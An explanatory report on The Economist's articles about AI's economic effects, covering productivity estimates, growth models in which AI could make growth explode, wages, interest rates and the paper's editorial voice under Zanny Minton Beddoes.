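# The Economist on AI's economic impact: productivity, jobs and explosive growth

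## The paper, its editor and the questions it asked about AI

The Economist is a London weekly that covers politics, business, economics and science, with a circulation of about 1.2m. Its staff call it a newspaper, though it looks like a magazine. Since July 2025 it has run a series of articles on how much artificial intelligence (AI) has added to economic output, whether it could cause explosive growth, and what happens to people's jobs.

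James Wilson, a hatmaker from Hawick, Scotland, founded the paper in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, tariffs that kept out imported grain and made bread expensive in Britain. Parliament repealed the tariffs three years later, but the paper continued. According to The Economist's *About us* page, it has never abandoned its belief in free trade and in "minimum interference by government, especially in the affairs of the market". Its staff call this outlook classical liberalism and say it is neither left-wing nor right-wing. In its answers to readers' questions, The Economist says it starts from the presumption that government should take power and wealth from individuals only when it has an excellent reason.

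Prospect's *What the Economist doesn't tell you*, a review of Alexander Zevin's critical history of the paper, calls The Economist the "house organ" of "actually existing liberalism", much as Pravda once spoke for actually existing socialism. Zevin worked mainly from the editorials and set aside most of the reporting, so the criticism applies more to the paper's opinions than to its figures. It is still relevant to AI, because a paper with this history will tend to expect markets to absorb a new technology. When it calls for the state to step in, it is moving further from its usual position than most newspapers would be.

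### Leaders, briefings and columns

Almost nothing in the print edition carries a byline. The main exception is special reports, which nearly always name their author. The founder used anonymity to make one writer look like many, and it now lets the staff write in a shared voice. The Economist credits its articles to a "hive mind". Colleagues write together, editors rework some pieces heavily, and the staff debate the editorials at weekly meetings open to the whole editorial department.

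How far an article represents The Economist's own opinion depends on where it runs. A leader is an unsigned editorial that states the paper's opinion. A briefing is a long article that explains a subject through reporting rather than argument, and it may describe at length a scenario the paper does not endorse. Articles in the Finance & economics section analyse data and research, usually with a point of view, but they do not set the paper's editorial position. Free exchange, a column in the same section, often discusses recent academic research on a single economic question. By Invitation publishes articles by outside contributors, who give their own views.

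A single issue can cover AI in most of these formats. On 25 July 2026 The Economist ran a leader on Elon Musk's forecasts for AI, an interview with him in the Business pages, a guest essay on "Muskian capitalism" and a Free exchange column on the Luddites, the machine-breaking textile workers of early 19th-century England. The briefing, however, was about military ties between China and Russia.

Articles in different formats can also suggest different views. In May 2026 the cover leader, The Economist's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), urged governments to prepare a safety-net, while in the finance pages The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) emphasised how unprecedented such a collapse would be. Neither article alone gives the paper's full view, though the leader better represents it.

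### What comes from Minton Beddoes herself

Zanny Minton Beddoes has been editor-in-chief since February 2015. She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, took a master's degree at Harvard and spent two years as an economist at the International Monetary Fund before joining the paper in 1994. She is responsible for its editorial line but did not necessarily write any given article. By tradition, an editor signs an editorial only on retiring.

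Other journalists are linked to some of the AI coverage. The Society of Professional Economists, a British association, lists Henry Curr's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), which has the same title as the July 2025 briefing, and gives his affiliation as The Economist. Callum Williams, a senior economics writer, discussed the history of technology and jobs on the paper's daily podcast, in The Economist's *Fired alarm* (2026), on the day the May 2026 articles came out. A podcast appearance is weaker evidence of authorship than a credit, but it shows who spoke for the paper on the subject. Tom Standage edits the annual volume of predictions. The press release in Editor and Publisher's *The Economist launches The World Ahead 2027* (2026) promoted that volume with the forecast that AI-led turmoil "appears all but certain", a phrase that should not be attributed to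 Minton Beddoes.

A man wrote the newsletter that The Economist sent subscribers with its May 2026 jobs cover. He found the prospect of an AI jobs apocalypse "terrifying", and wrote as someone who enjoys "his job".

The archived email of the newsletter for the July 2025 issue has no signature either, but it is fairly safe to infer that Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, wrote it. Its author describes public and private conversations with the leading figures in AI, and Minton Beddoes had been holding such conversations on stage. She wrote that these talks left her "dizzy at the scale of change that is imminent", and both excited and alarmed. Many of the people building the technology expected AI to outcompete the average human at all cognitive tasks within a handful of years, some of them by 2027. She did not vouch for the date, but wrote that if the prediction was even close, the effects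 would match "anything in the history of the world economy".

She introduced two briefings, one on AI's catastrophic risks and a "more upbeat" one on its economic consequences, which she called astonishing and underappreciated. She wrote that explosive growth was possible and would profoundly affect living standards, labour markets and asset prices. All of this depends on the AI companies being right. The newsletter also overlaps with the paper's official line, as its sentence about the history of the world economy appears almost word for word in that week's leader. It is therefore good evidence of how she felt about the subject, but not of any view she holds independently of her colleagues.

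Her fullest remarks in her own name came at Davos on 20 January 2026, in a half-hour session with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *The Day After AGI* (2026), from Digital Watch, summarises their discussion of when human-level AI would arrive and what would follow. She moderated, which she compared to chairing a conversation between the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, but she also took a position on employment. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, she tells Hassabis that so far "we haven't actually seen any discernible impact on the labour market". American unemployment had risen slightly, but she attributed that to companies having hired too many people after the pandemic. If anything, she thought, firms were hiring people to build AI.

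She then asked whether AI would follow the pattern economists expect, in which new jobs replace old ones. Economists call the contrary belief, that there is a fixed amount of work, the lump of labour fallacy. She said the evidence so far seemed to support the economists.

Neither guest quite agreed. Hassabis expected new and better jobs in the near term, but thought that 2026 would bring the first effects on internships and junior posts. Amodei thought he could already see the first effects in software, including at his own company, and stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Their evidence was thin, with Hassabis citing a slowdown in hiring that he could "feel", and both men run companies that sell the technology. She relied on studies that the paper had already written about, so her remark restates the paper's reading of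 the data and does not independently confirm it.

She also asked Hassabis whether AI would prove a "normal technology", in which latecomers can catch up, or a race that the first company to build self-improving models wins outright. Her paper had considered the first idea in an article that it also released as a podcast, The Economist's *New normal*. She then raised the danger of a popular backlash, comparing AI with globalisation. In the 1990s, she recalled, trade displaced some jobs, governments neglected the people who lost out, and the public turned against globalisation. The comparison is telling because her paper was founded to promote free trade, and her criticism of governments fits well with the call for a safety-net four months later. She closed by suggesting that everyone should hope the technology takes longer than its makers expect.

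The editor and the paper's parent company both have connections to the AI industry. Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) notes that her husband, Sebastian Mallaby, wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, and she has interviewed that company's chief on stage at least twice. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined the parent company's board in 2019 and was still on it in October 2021. The board manages the business, but independent trustees must approve the choice of editor, which is meant to protect the journalism from the owners.

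### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. GDP growth is the rate at which that total rises, normally after removing inflation. America's GDP grew by 2.2% in 2025. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) sets out three scenarios from Anthropic, in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. The spread of broadband in the late 1990s added about one percentage point to American growth, taking it to around 5%.

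Small differences in these growth rates compound into large differences in the size of the economy. An economy growing at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 29 years at 2.4%, 13 years at 5.4% and just under five at 15.4%.

Explosive growth is faster still. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog on technology and innovation, quotes the July 2025 briefing on the hope in Silicon Valley that AI will "lift annual GDP growth to 20-30% a year, or more". That is roughly ten times the modern norm. At 30% an economy would double in under three years and be almost 14 times as large after a decade. Even the scenario that Anthropic labels "extreme" assumes slower growth than this.

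*How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) defines labour productivity as output divided by the hours people worked to produce it. Output can grow because people work more hours or because each hour yields more, but only the second raises labour productivity.

An hour may yield more simply because the worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity is what remains of output growth after economists subtract the contributions of extra labour and extra capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. They weight each by its share of national income, commonly about two-thirds for labour and one-third for capital:

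growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (2/3 × growth in hours) − (1/3 × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 3%. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises by about 2%. Extra hours account for 0.67 percentage points of output growth and extra capital for 1 point, which leaves total factor productivity growth of about 1.3%. A boom in AI data centres adds capital, so it can raise output per hour even if the economy gets no better at using what it has.

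Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, and the July 2025 issue contained two. The newsletter and the leader defined it as AI that beats the average human at all cognitive tasks. The briefing used a less strict definition, which this report adopts, of AI "capable of outperforming most people at most desk jobs". At Davos, Hassabis used a stricter definition than either, counting working robots as part of AGI. People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently.

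Superintelligence means AI vastly more capable than any human. The July 2025 issue used the word in its headline, though most of its economic analysis depends only on AGI.

### The main articles

The same article can appear under several headlines, so the table lists articles under the paper's own online titles where possible. The Economist's *America is experiencing a productivity miracle* (2026) appeared in print as "The Lazarus effect". The Nightly, an Australian news site that republishes the paper's work, ran "The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)" under the headline *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The January 2026 article on office work drew a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *Fact-checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*.

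| Date | Article | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 (issue) | The economics of superintelligence | Leader | What would it mean for the economy if AI outdid the average person at all mental work? |
| 26 July 2025 (issue) | What if AI made the world's economic growth explode? | Briefing | How would AGI change growth, wages and asset prices? |
| 26 January 2026 | Why AI won't wipe out white-collar jobs | Article | What will AI do to office work? |
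| February 2026 | The AI productivity boom is not here (yet) | Article | Is AI the reason America's output grew briskly while hiring slowed? |
| 14 May 2026 | Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse | Leader | What should governments do in case AI destroys jobs on a large scale? |
| 14 May 2026 | The jobs apocalypse: a (very) short history | Finance & economics | Has technology ever caused mass unemployment? |
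| 16 May 2026 (issue) | America is experiencing a productivity miracle | Finance & economics | Has American productivity growth revived? |
| May 2026 | Is AI putting graduates out of work already? | Finance & economics | Does AI explain the weak market for new graduates? |
| May 2026 | How to share the AI windfall | Free exchange | Are taxes enough to spread the gains? |
| 25 July 2026 (issue) | Should you be afraid of Elon Musk? | Leader | How seriously should people take Musk's forecasts for AI? |
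| 25 July 2026 (issue) | A history of Luddism | Free exchange | Who decides how fast a technology spreads? |

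## How much has AI added to productivity so far?

The Economist already doubted AI's effect on output in July 2024. *A sequence of zeroes*, which ran online as "What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?", reported that only 5% of American businesses had used AI in the previous fortnight. Output per hour in America was still below its pre-2020 trend, and The Economist saw little sign of AI having much effect on anything beyond the west coast.

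The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, but employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, which raised employment by just 0.1%. Output per worker therefore rose by about 2%. By February 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had predicted that AI would soon bring noticeable productivity gains, and Kevin Warsh, then Donald Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, was counting on them to help tame inflation. In "The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)", The Economist argued that the evidence for such gains was thin.

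### Growth without hiring

The gap between output growth and employment growth was not especially unusual, since output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. The Economist used GDP and total hours worked to estimate that productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below the long-run average of about 2% and far below the rate during the internet boom.

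The rise in productivity also had explanations other than the use of AI. Tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. That raises the national average even if the remaining workers produce no more than before. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

The Economist cited an estimate by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, that investment in data centres produced roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2025) gives the figure as 92%, for a category of equipment and software that made up only 4% of GDP. The February article leaves out Furman's caveat that, without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of what AI spending contributed.

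*The Economist*'s last piece of evidence was research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which put underlying productivity gains close to zero. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), contrasts growth of 0.2% over a year on the San Francisco measure with an official 1.8% for labour productivity in the fourth quarter of 2025. The comparison overstates the discrepancy, because the 1.8% is one quarter's growth at an annual rate and the San Francisco series tracks total factor productivity, not output per hour. The San Francisco series also removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively.

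### The February calculation

To estimate AI's own contribution, The Economist multiplied the share of work in which people use it by the gain when they do. Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues found that 41% of American workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. But only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of all work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

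If AI raises output by a fraction g in the hours that involve it, and those hours are a share s of the total, average output per hour is 1 + s × g times what it would otherwise be. AI then adds to growth only as s or g rises. The paper held g fixed, at 15% for the low estimate and 30% for the high one:

(5.7% − 4.1%) × 15% = 0.24 percentage points

(5.7% − 4.1%) × 30% = 0.48 percentage points

The Economist rounded this to 0.25-0.5 percentage points of productivity growth over the past year. AI would then account for between an eighth and a quarter of the 1.9% total.

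As a rough check, a similar calculation for the level of productivity, rather than its growth, suggests that AI was raising output per hour by 4.1% × 15-30%, or about 0.6-1.2%, in late 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, estimated 1.1% by asking users how much time they had saved, which came to 5.4% of their hours. The agreement is encouraging, though people may misjudge the time they save.

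The 15-30% figure comes from *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review that found gains of this size in field experiments, where people use AI in their actual jobs, and gains of 20-60% in controlled trials. It also cites two well-known studies. In one, ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by nearly 40%, which implies about two-thirds more output per hour. In the other, consultants at Boston Consulting Group improved by 12-25% on realistic professional tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same 15-30% range for real-world settings, but it also cites a review of earlier studies, so it adds no new measurement.

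An estimate of 15-30% may be too high for the economy as a whole. More than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, and most office work is messier. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, in which researchers study a change caused by an employer or an event. But the review dates from September 2025 and most of its studies used GPT-based models, so it may understate what newer systems can do.

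The Economist called its result "almost certainly too generous". The calculation assumes that workers put every saved minute to productive use, but they may slack off or fill the time with less valuable work. Some studies found that people work longer when they have AI, and others found that it generates low-quality "slop" that somebody then has to edit or check.

However, the figures for hours cover less than a year, from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the full-year contribution could be higher. If the interval was eight months and use kept growing at the same pace, it would be 0.36-0.72 points.

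The calculation also leaves out any gain from reorganising a firm around AI. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, they became only a little more efficient. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their floor plans around electric power. Computers followed a similar course, and much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s came from retailers that used them to transform logistics and stock control.

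The Economist cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors as evidence that firms have barely started using AI. It found that executives spent only about 1.5 hours a week using AI, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Executives are not typical users, and a gain of half a percent would be hard for any manager to notice, so the survey is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

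The method also misses the gains from tasks that software agents take over completely. It counts only human hours that involve AI, so the hours people used to spend on those tasks disappear from the data. This omission matters more as agents improve.

### A miracle with other causes

Three months later The Economist was much more positive about productivity, though not about AI's contribution to it. In "America is experiencing a productivity miracle" (May 2026), it called productivity growth over the previous five years or so the fastest in around two decades. Productivity had risen by 2% a year, compared with 1% for most of the 2010s.

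This fits with February's estimate of 1.9%, which the paper described as slightly below average, because the two articles use different baselines. A rate of 2% is twice that of the 2010s but about the same as the long-run average, so the "miracle" is a return to normal after a very bad decade.

The May article rules out AI as the cause mainly because productivity picked up in the early 2020s, while large language models came into serious commercial use only in the year or so before publication. The Economist also examined official data by sector. The information industry, which includes software, had the fastest productivity growth between 2019 and 2024, at around 6% a year, but that was no faster than in 2000-19. Some of the biggest accelerations were in professional services and management, where The Economist thought businesses had finally made full use of smartphones, cloud computing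 and videoconferencing.

The Economist also credited oil and gas, and electricity that costs Americans about half what Europeans pay. It cited America's flexible labour market too. During the pandemic America mostly gave people cash instead of tying them to their old jobs, so many of those laid off found new work at more efficient firms. These explanations are plausible, but The Economist did not measure how much each contributed. Cheap electricity is the weakest, since it explains America's advantage over Europe better than it explains a speed-up within America.

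The article's figures for productivity growth also vary widely with the measure used. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.2% per worker with farmers included, or 2.1% per hour in non-farm business. The difference is nearly twice the highest estimate of AI's contribution in The Economist's February calculation. A contribution of that size could be real and still be impossible to detect in the national totals.

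### Evidence from the second half of 2026

In November, Federal Reserve researchers reached much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper that does not represent the Fed's views. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far, but expect the eventual effects to be large and persistent. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers did most of the analysis in June, so it misses the latest data.

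Axios' *Productivity is booming* reports a July 2026 analysis of the sources of productivity growth by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe. Output per hour had risen by 2.5% over the previous year, compared with an average of 1.6% over 20 years, while total factor productivity had barely changed. Productivity grew faster in industries that use a lot of AI, but it had done so before the pandemic too. Tedeschi concluded that companies were using their existing capital more intensively, with longer factory runs, fuller hotels, and busier server racks and clusters of AI chips. The last two examples suggest that some of the heavier use probably reflects demand for AI.

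Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think-tank in Washington, offers a different explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since been running down the surplus. Industries that kept the most spare workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours worked. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted that slowdown, or which industries' productivity accelerated. But the industry data end in 2024, so his test misses most of the growth in commercial use of AI.

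All of these accounts give AI a small role, but they differ on whether the gains will continue. The Economist told readers to expect the miracle to continue. If Luck is right, the gains will stop once firms have shed their spare workers. The gains Tedeschi describes are also limited, because a factory cannot run for more than 24 hours a day.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) returned to the data-centre boom, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to simulate America without it. By the third quarter of 2026 spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The gap was mostly because about one percentage point of the extra spending went on foreign equipment, which statisticians count as investment but subtract again as imports when they calculate GDP. The accompanying stockmarket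 boom also encouraged people to spend more, bringing the total effect to about 0.6%.

This makes the "90% of growth" figure in the February article look misleading. That figure shows how large the investment was relative to growth, not how much smaller the economy would have been without it. Furman's 0.3% also measures something different from The Economist's 0.24-0.48 points. His figure is the total change in the level of GDP since mid-2024 from building data centres, whereas The Economist was estimating one year's gain from using AI at work. Furman sees signs of higher productivity from using AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

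He was more specific in a July interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026). He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He calculated that productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that period, which compounds to roughly 14%. His estimate of AI's contribution over more than six years is about what the top of The Economist's range implies for a single year, which supports the newspaper's suspicion that its own estimate was too high.

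### Economists who see AI in the figures

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reached the opposite conclusion a few days before the February article. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. He explained the delay with a "J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on a new technology with little to show for it and see the gains later. He thought America was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". He also found a small group of companies using AI agents to automate whole processes, finishing in hours what used to take weeks.

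When Brynjolfsson's estimate came out, forecasters expected fourth-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. The official figure, released on February 20th, was 1.4%. That shortfall takes nearly 0.6 percentage points off growth over the four quarters, which could explain much of the gap between his 2.7% and the paper's 1.9%. The J-curve is also hard to test in the short run, because weak productivity figures fit the theory as well as strong ones do. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

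Others have moved towards his view. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity* that the gains in individual studies were not yet appearing in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he said they were. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from America's Bureau of Economic Analysis, offers some support at the industry level. In its main model, AI raises productivity, although the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

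The best evidence that AI has raised productivity appeared in October. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector's growth had averaged 7.68% since 2010. In May The Economist found no acceleration in the sector, but its sector data ended in 2024.

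The information sector employs only 1.8% of American workers, but by The Economist's figures it produces about 5.4% of output. At that share, growing six points faster than usual would add roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth, within the range the paper calculated in February. The data cover only one year. The sector also includes data centres, so part of the jump may come from companies selling computing power to AI developers rather than from workers getting more done with AI. A similar acceleration in law, accounting or consulting, which buy AI but do not make it, would be much stronger evidence that AI tools are raising productivity.

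## Could AI make economic growth explode?

The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year in the 17 centuries before 1700, by 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, and by an average of 2.8% a year in the 20th century. Curr opens the July 2025 briefing with these figures because they are the best historical argument that growth could explode, since it has sped up before.

The Economist's leader that week, *The economics of superintelligence* (2025), describes the earlier acceleration as a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better ideas supported more people. The loop was slow because it needed new human talent, and it weakened once richer families chose to have fewer children. Computers don't have these limits, so the loop could run much faster if AI could produce ideas and its owners reinvested enough of the proceeds in more computers.

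The Economist wrote that Silicon Valley's claim deserves thought even from readers who don't give it high odds of being right. It did not forecast explosive growth itself.

### Automating production

Investment alone cannot normally sustain growth. A workshop that buys a second lathe but has only one machinist gains little from it. If machines could do the machinist's job as well, this limit would disappear and output would rise in proportion to the stock of capital. Suppose each unit of capital produces A units of output a year, people save and reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out. Then:

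growth = s × A − d

If an economy saves 30% of its output, each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, and capital depreciates by 5% a year, the economy grows by 30% × 1/3 − 5% = 5% a year.

The formula comes from *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023). The briefing cites the review for the conclusion that even complete automation of production would not make growth explode if technology did not improve, and that growth would instead settle at a constant rate.

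But a constant growth rate can still be high. Trammell and Korinek revised their review two months after the briefing came out, and they write in the new abstract that automating production alone would "dramatically raise the growth rate". They describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. With the same saving and depreciation as above, growth of 20% requires an A of about 0.83, so each machine would have to produce five-sixths of its own value every year instead of a third. That would be hard for robots to achieve, but the formula allows it.

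Slow technical progress would also raise growth much more in an automated economy. In another of their models, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that investment cannot increase. Today those are mainly workers, who receive about 67% of income, so technical progress of 1% a year produces annual growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced workers and only land and natural resources remained scarce, with 5% of income, the same rate of progress would produce annual growth of 20%.

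### Automating ideas

The briefing argues that explosive growth requires AI to improve technology as well. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, and the growth rate rises. If A in the first example grew by 10% a year, economic growth would climb from 5% to about 21% in a decade.

Whether automated research could sustain faster growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues which implies that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of 1%. Suppose machines do all the research but people are still essential to production. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines. Those machines improve technology by a third of 1%, and the next round adds a ninth of 1%. Because the gains keep shrinking, growth would speed up for a while and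 then slow again.

Computing could be different. The same measure is about 5 in semiconductors, though that assumes the industry learned nothing from others, and it appears to be above 1 in software. With a value above 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the one before.

Automating production would also strengthen the loop, because every advance in technology would generate income to buy more machines. Trammell and Korinek's equations, combined with the Bloom estimate, imply that the loop sustains itself once capital earns more than two-thirds of the income from production. Capital's share in America is about 40%.

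*Explosive growth from AI automation*, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023)

A second review of growth models similarly concludes that the models often predict explosive growth by default if AI can replace people on most or all tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share the assumption that produces the result.

### Epoch's projection and its critics

Both July articles cite a projection by Epoch AI, a think-tank that studies trends in AI. In its model, annual growth passes 20% once AI can automate about a third of tasks, and then keeps rising. The model assumes that investors put the large early returns from automation back into hardware and software research. It also assumes enormous spending, with an optimal investment in AI of $25trn for 2025. That is 50 times the size of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and roughly four-fifths of America's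 annual output. Nobody was investing on that scale, so the model is more useful for showing what is possible than for forecasting growth.

Anson Ho of Epoch told The Economist that the model is "definitely wrong", but that it is hard to tell why. Economists think it overstates the incentive to invest in research, since much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. AI companies tell him he underestimates what will happen once AGI can improve itself. The leader repeated the projection without Ho's remark, and its only warning was to call Epoch "bullish".

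Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise global GDP by no more than 1-2% in total over a decade. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) puts Acemoglu's forecast at about 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with Epoch's 20%.

Much of the gap comes from how many tasks each side expects AI to take over. Acemoglu assumes that AI can do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than workers can. Even if AI did those tasks for free, costs would fall by only about 5%, so this assumption largely determines his forecast. The briefing points out that the assumption rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable. Acemoglu's other argument, which he made in a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, has held up better. He wrote that it takes time to perfect applications of AI and for complex organisations to adopt them.

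Tyler Cowen of George Mason University is largely bullish about AI but expects change to come more slowly than the technology allows. As AI gets stronger, he told The Economist, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". He counts energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity among those factors. In 2017 Philippe Aghion and co-authors raised a different possibility: AI might make researchers better at finding ideas but cannot increase the number of ideas to be found, just as better fishermen cannot add fish to a pond.

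William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, found that if the feedback loops run at full strength, output becomes infinite at a finite date, known as the singularity. The Economist treats this as proof that the model must eventually fail. That is right, but it rules out only infinite output, and ten years of growth at 20% a year would multiply output only about sixfold.

### Cost disease

Growth can also slow because people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever AI makes cheap. In 1909 Americans spent 43% of their income on 3,400 calories of food a day. They now spend 11% on 3,900. Because farming became far more productive, it now matters much less to overall growth.

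An economy's growth rate is roughly the average across its sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose output grows by 30% a year in the automated sector and by 1% everywhere else. If the automated sector has 60% of spending:

60% × 30% + 40% × 1% = 18.4%

If its share falls to 10%:

10% × 30% + 90% × 1% = 3.9%

Child care and restaurant meals take up a growing share of spending because nobody has found a way to produce them much more efficiently. Economists call this the cost disease, or the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

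The share falls faster when prices respond more strongly. If the relative price of automated goods fell by about 2% for every 1% rise in their relative output, the share would drop from 60% to 10% in around ten years, and overall growth would fall below 10% after about five years. The economy would still nearly triple in size over the decade, so in this example the cost disease shortens the explosion but does not prevent it.

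Dominic Coey of Meta told The Economist that AGI could transform life even if the cost disease held down measured GDP. Smartphones and free online services changed the world without seeming to affect growth much. A superintelligence might also remove some of the bottlenecks, for instance by speeding up progress in robotics.

### Wages

The price of running an AGI would cap the pay of anyone it could replace. If $5 of computing did an hour of a lawyer's work, no firm would pay the lawyer more than $5 for that hour, and the cap would fall as computing got cheaper.

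People whose skills AI could not copy, and whose work it made more valuable, would be in the opposite position. In Nordhaus's model, wages explode when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. Workers' share of income still shrinks, because the economy grows even faster. If output rose tenfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 20%, their total pay would more than triple.

Most people would be neither superstars nor owners of much capital. If robotics lagged, many office workers would have to move into physical or personal work, such as plumbing or coaching sports. The Economist thought spending by the newly rich could push up wages in those jobs. These workers could buy factory goods and digital entertainment for almost nothing, but might be able to afford less child care and fewer restaurant meals than they do today.

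Trammell and Korinek are less sure that wages would rise. They find that wages depend on how scarce natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve fastest. If land is scarce and machines are perfect substitutes for people, better machines can push wages down even as output grows rapidly.

### Interest rates and share prices

Most people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer a higher interest rate to persuade them. Frank Ramsey, an early 20th-century economist, expressed this as:

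r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5%, and growth of 20% gives 41%.

Explosive growth could therefore make share prices fall. If dividends grow at a steady rate g for ever, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g, where r is the discount rate. At 2% growth, r exceeds g by 3 percentage points and the share is worth about 33 times the dividend. At 20% growth, the gap is 21 points and the share is worth less than five times the dividend. The dividend would have to rise about sevenfold to keep the price unchanged.

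The result depends heavily on θ. If θ is 1, the gap stays at 1 point however fast the economy grows, and share prices rise in line with dividends. If θ is below 1, faster growth makes shares more valuable relative to their dividends. According to the briefing, macroeconomists tend to think interest rates rise by more than growth, while finance professors tend to think they rise by less. Trevor Chow and colleagues call the net effect on average share prices "ambiguous".

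Other assets are no safer. Cash would earn the higher interest rate, but inflation could erode it if central banks reacted too slowly. Land is scarce, and AI companies might want it for data centres and solar panels, but its price is especially sensitive to interest rates. Heavily indebted governments would collect more tax and pay much more interest.

In July 2025 investors were not preparing for explosive growth. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that bond yields had on average fallen around the release of new AI models, whereas Ramsey's rule implies that news of faster growth should raise them. This suggests that investors did not see the releases as steps towards explosive growth. The evidence is limited, however, because yields respond to surprises, and even an impressive model could lower them if it was slightly worse than expected.

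### The argument in late 2026

The briefing cited a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would probably start producing "novel insights" in 2026. AI has gone well beyond that. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites the solution as evidence that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. The solution makes it much harder to argue that AI cannot produce important ideas. But it is weaker evidence that AI can get past Cowen's bottlenecks, because a proof doesn't require a factory, clinical trial or customers.

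Moll and Imas nevertheless think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10-15 years, and call 4-5% a more reasonable baseline.

They suggest thinking about how much richer people will be, rather than how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% it would be ten times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30. This is a useful check on casual forecasts, but sounding absurd is not evidence against a forecast, since the growth of the past 300 years would have sounded just as absurd in 1700.

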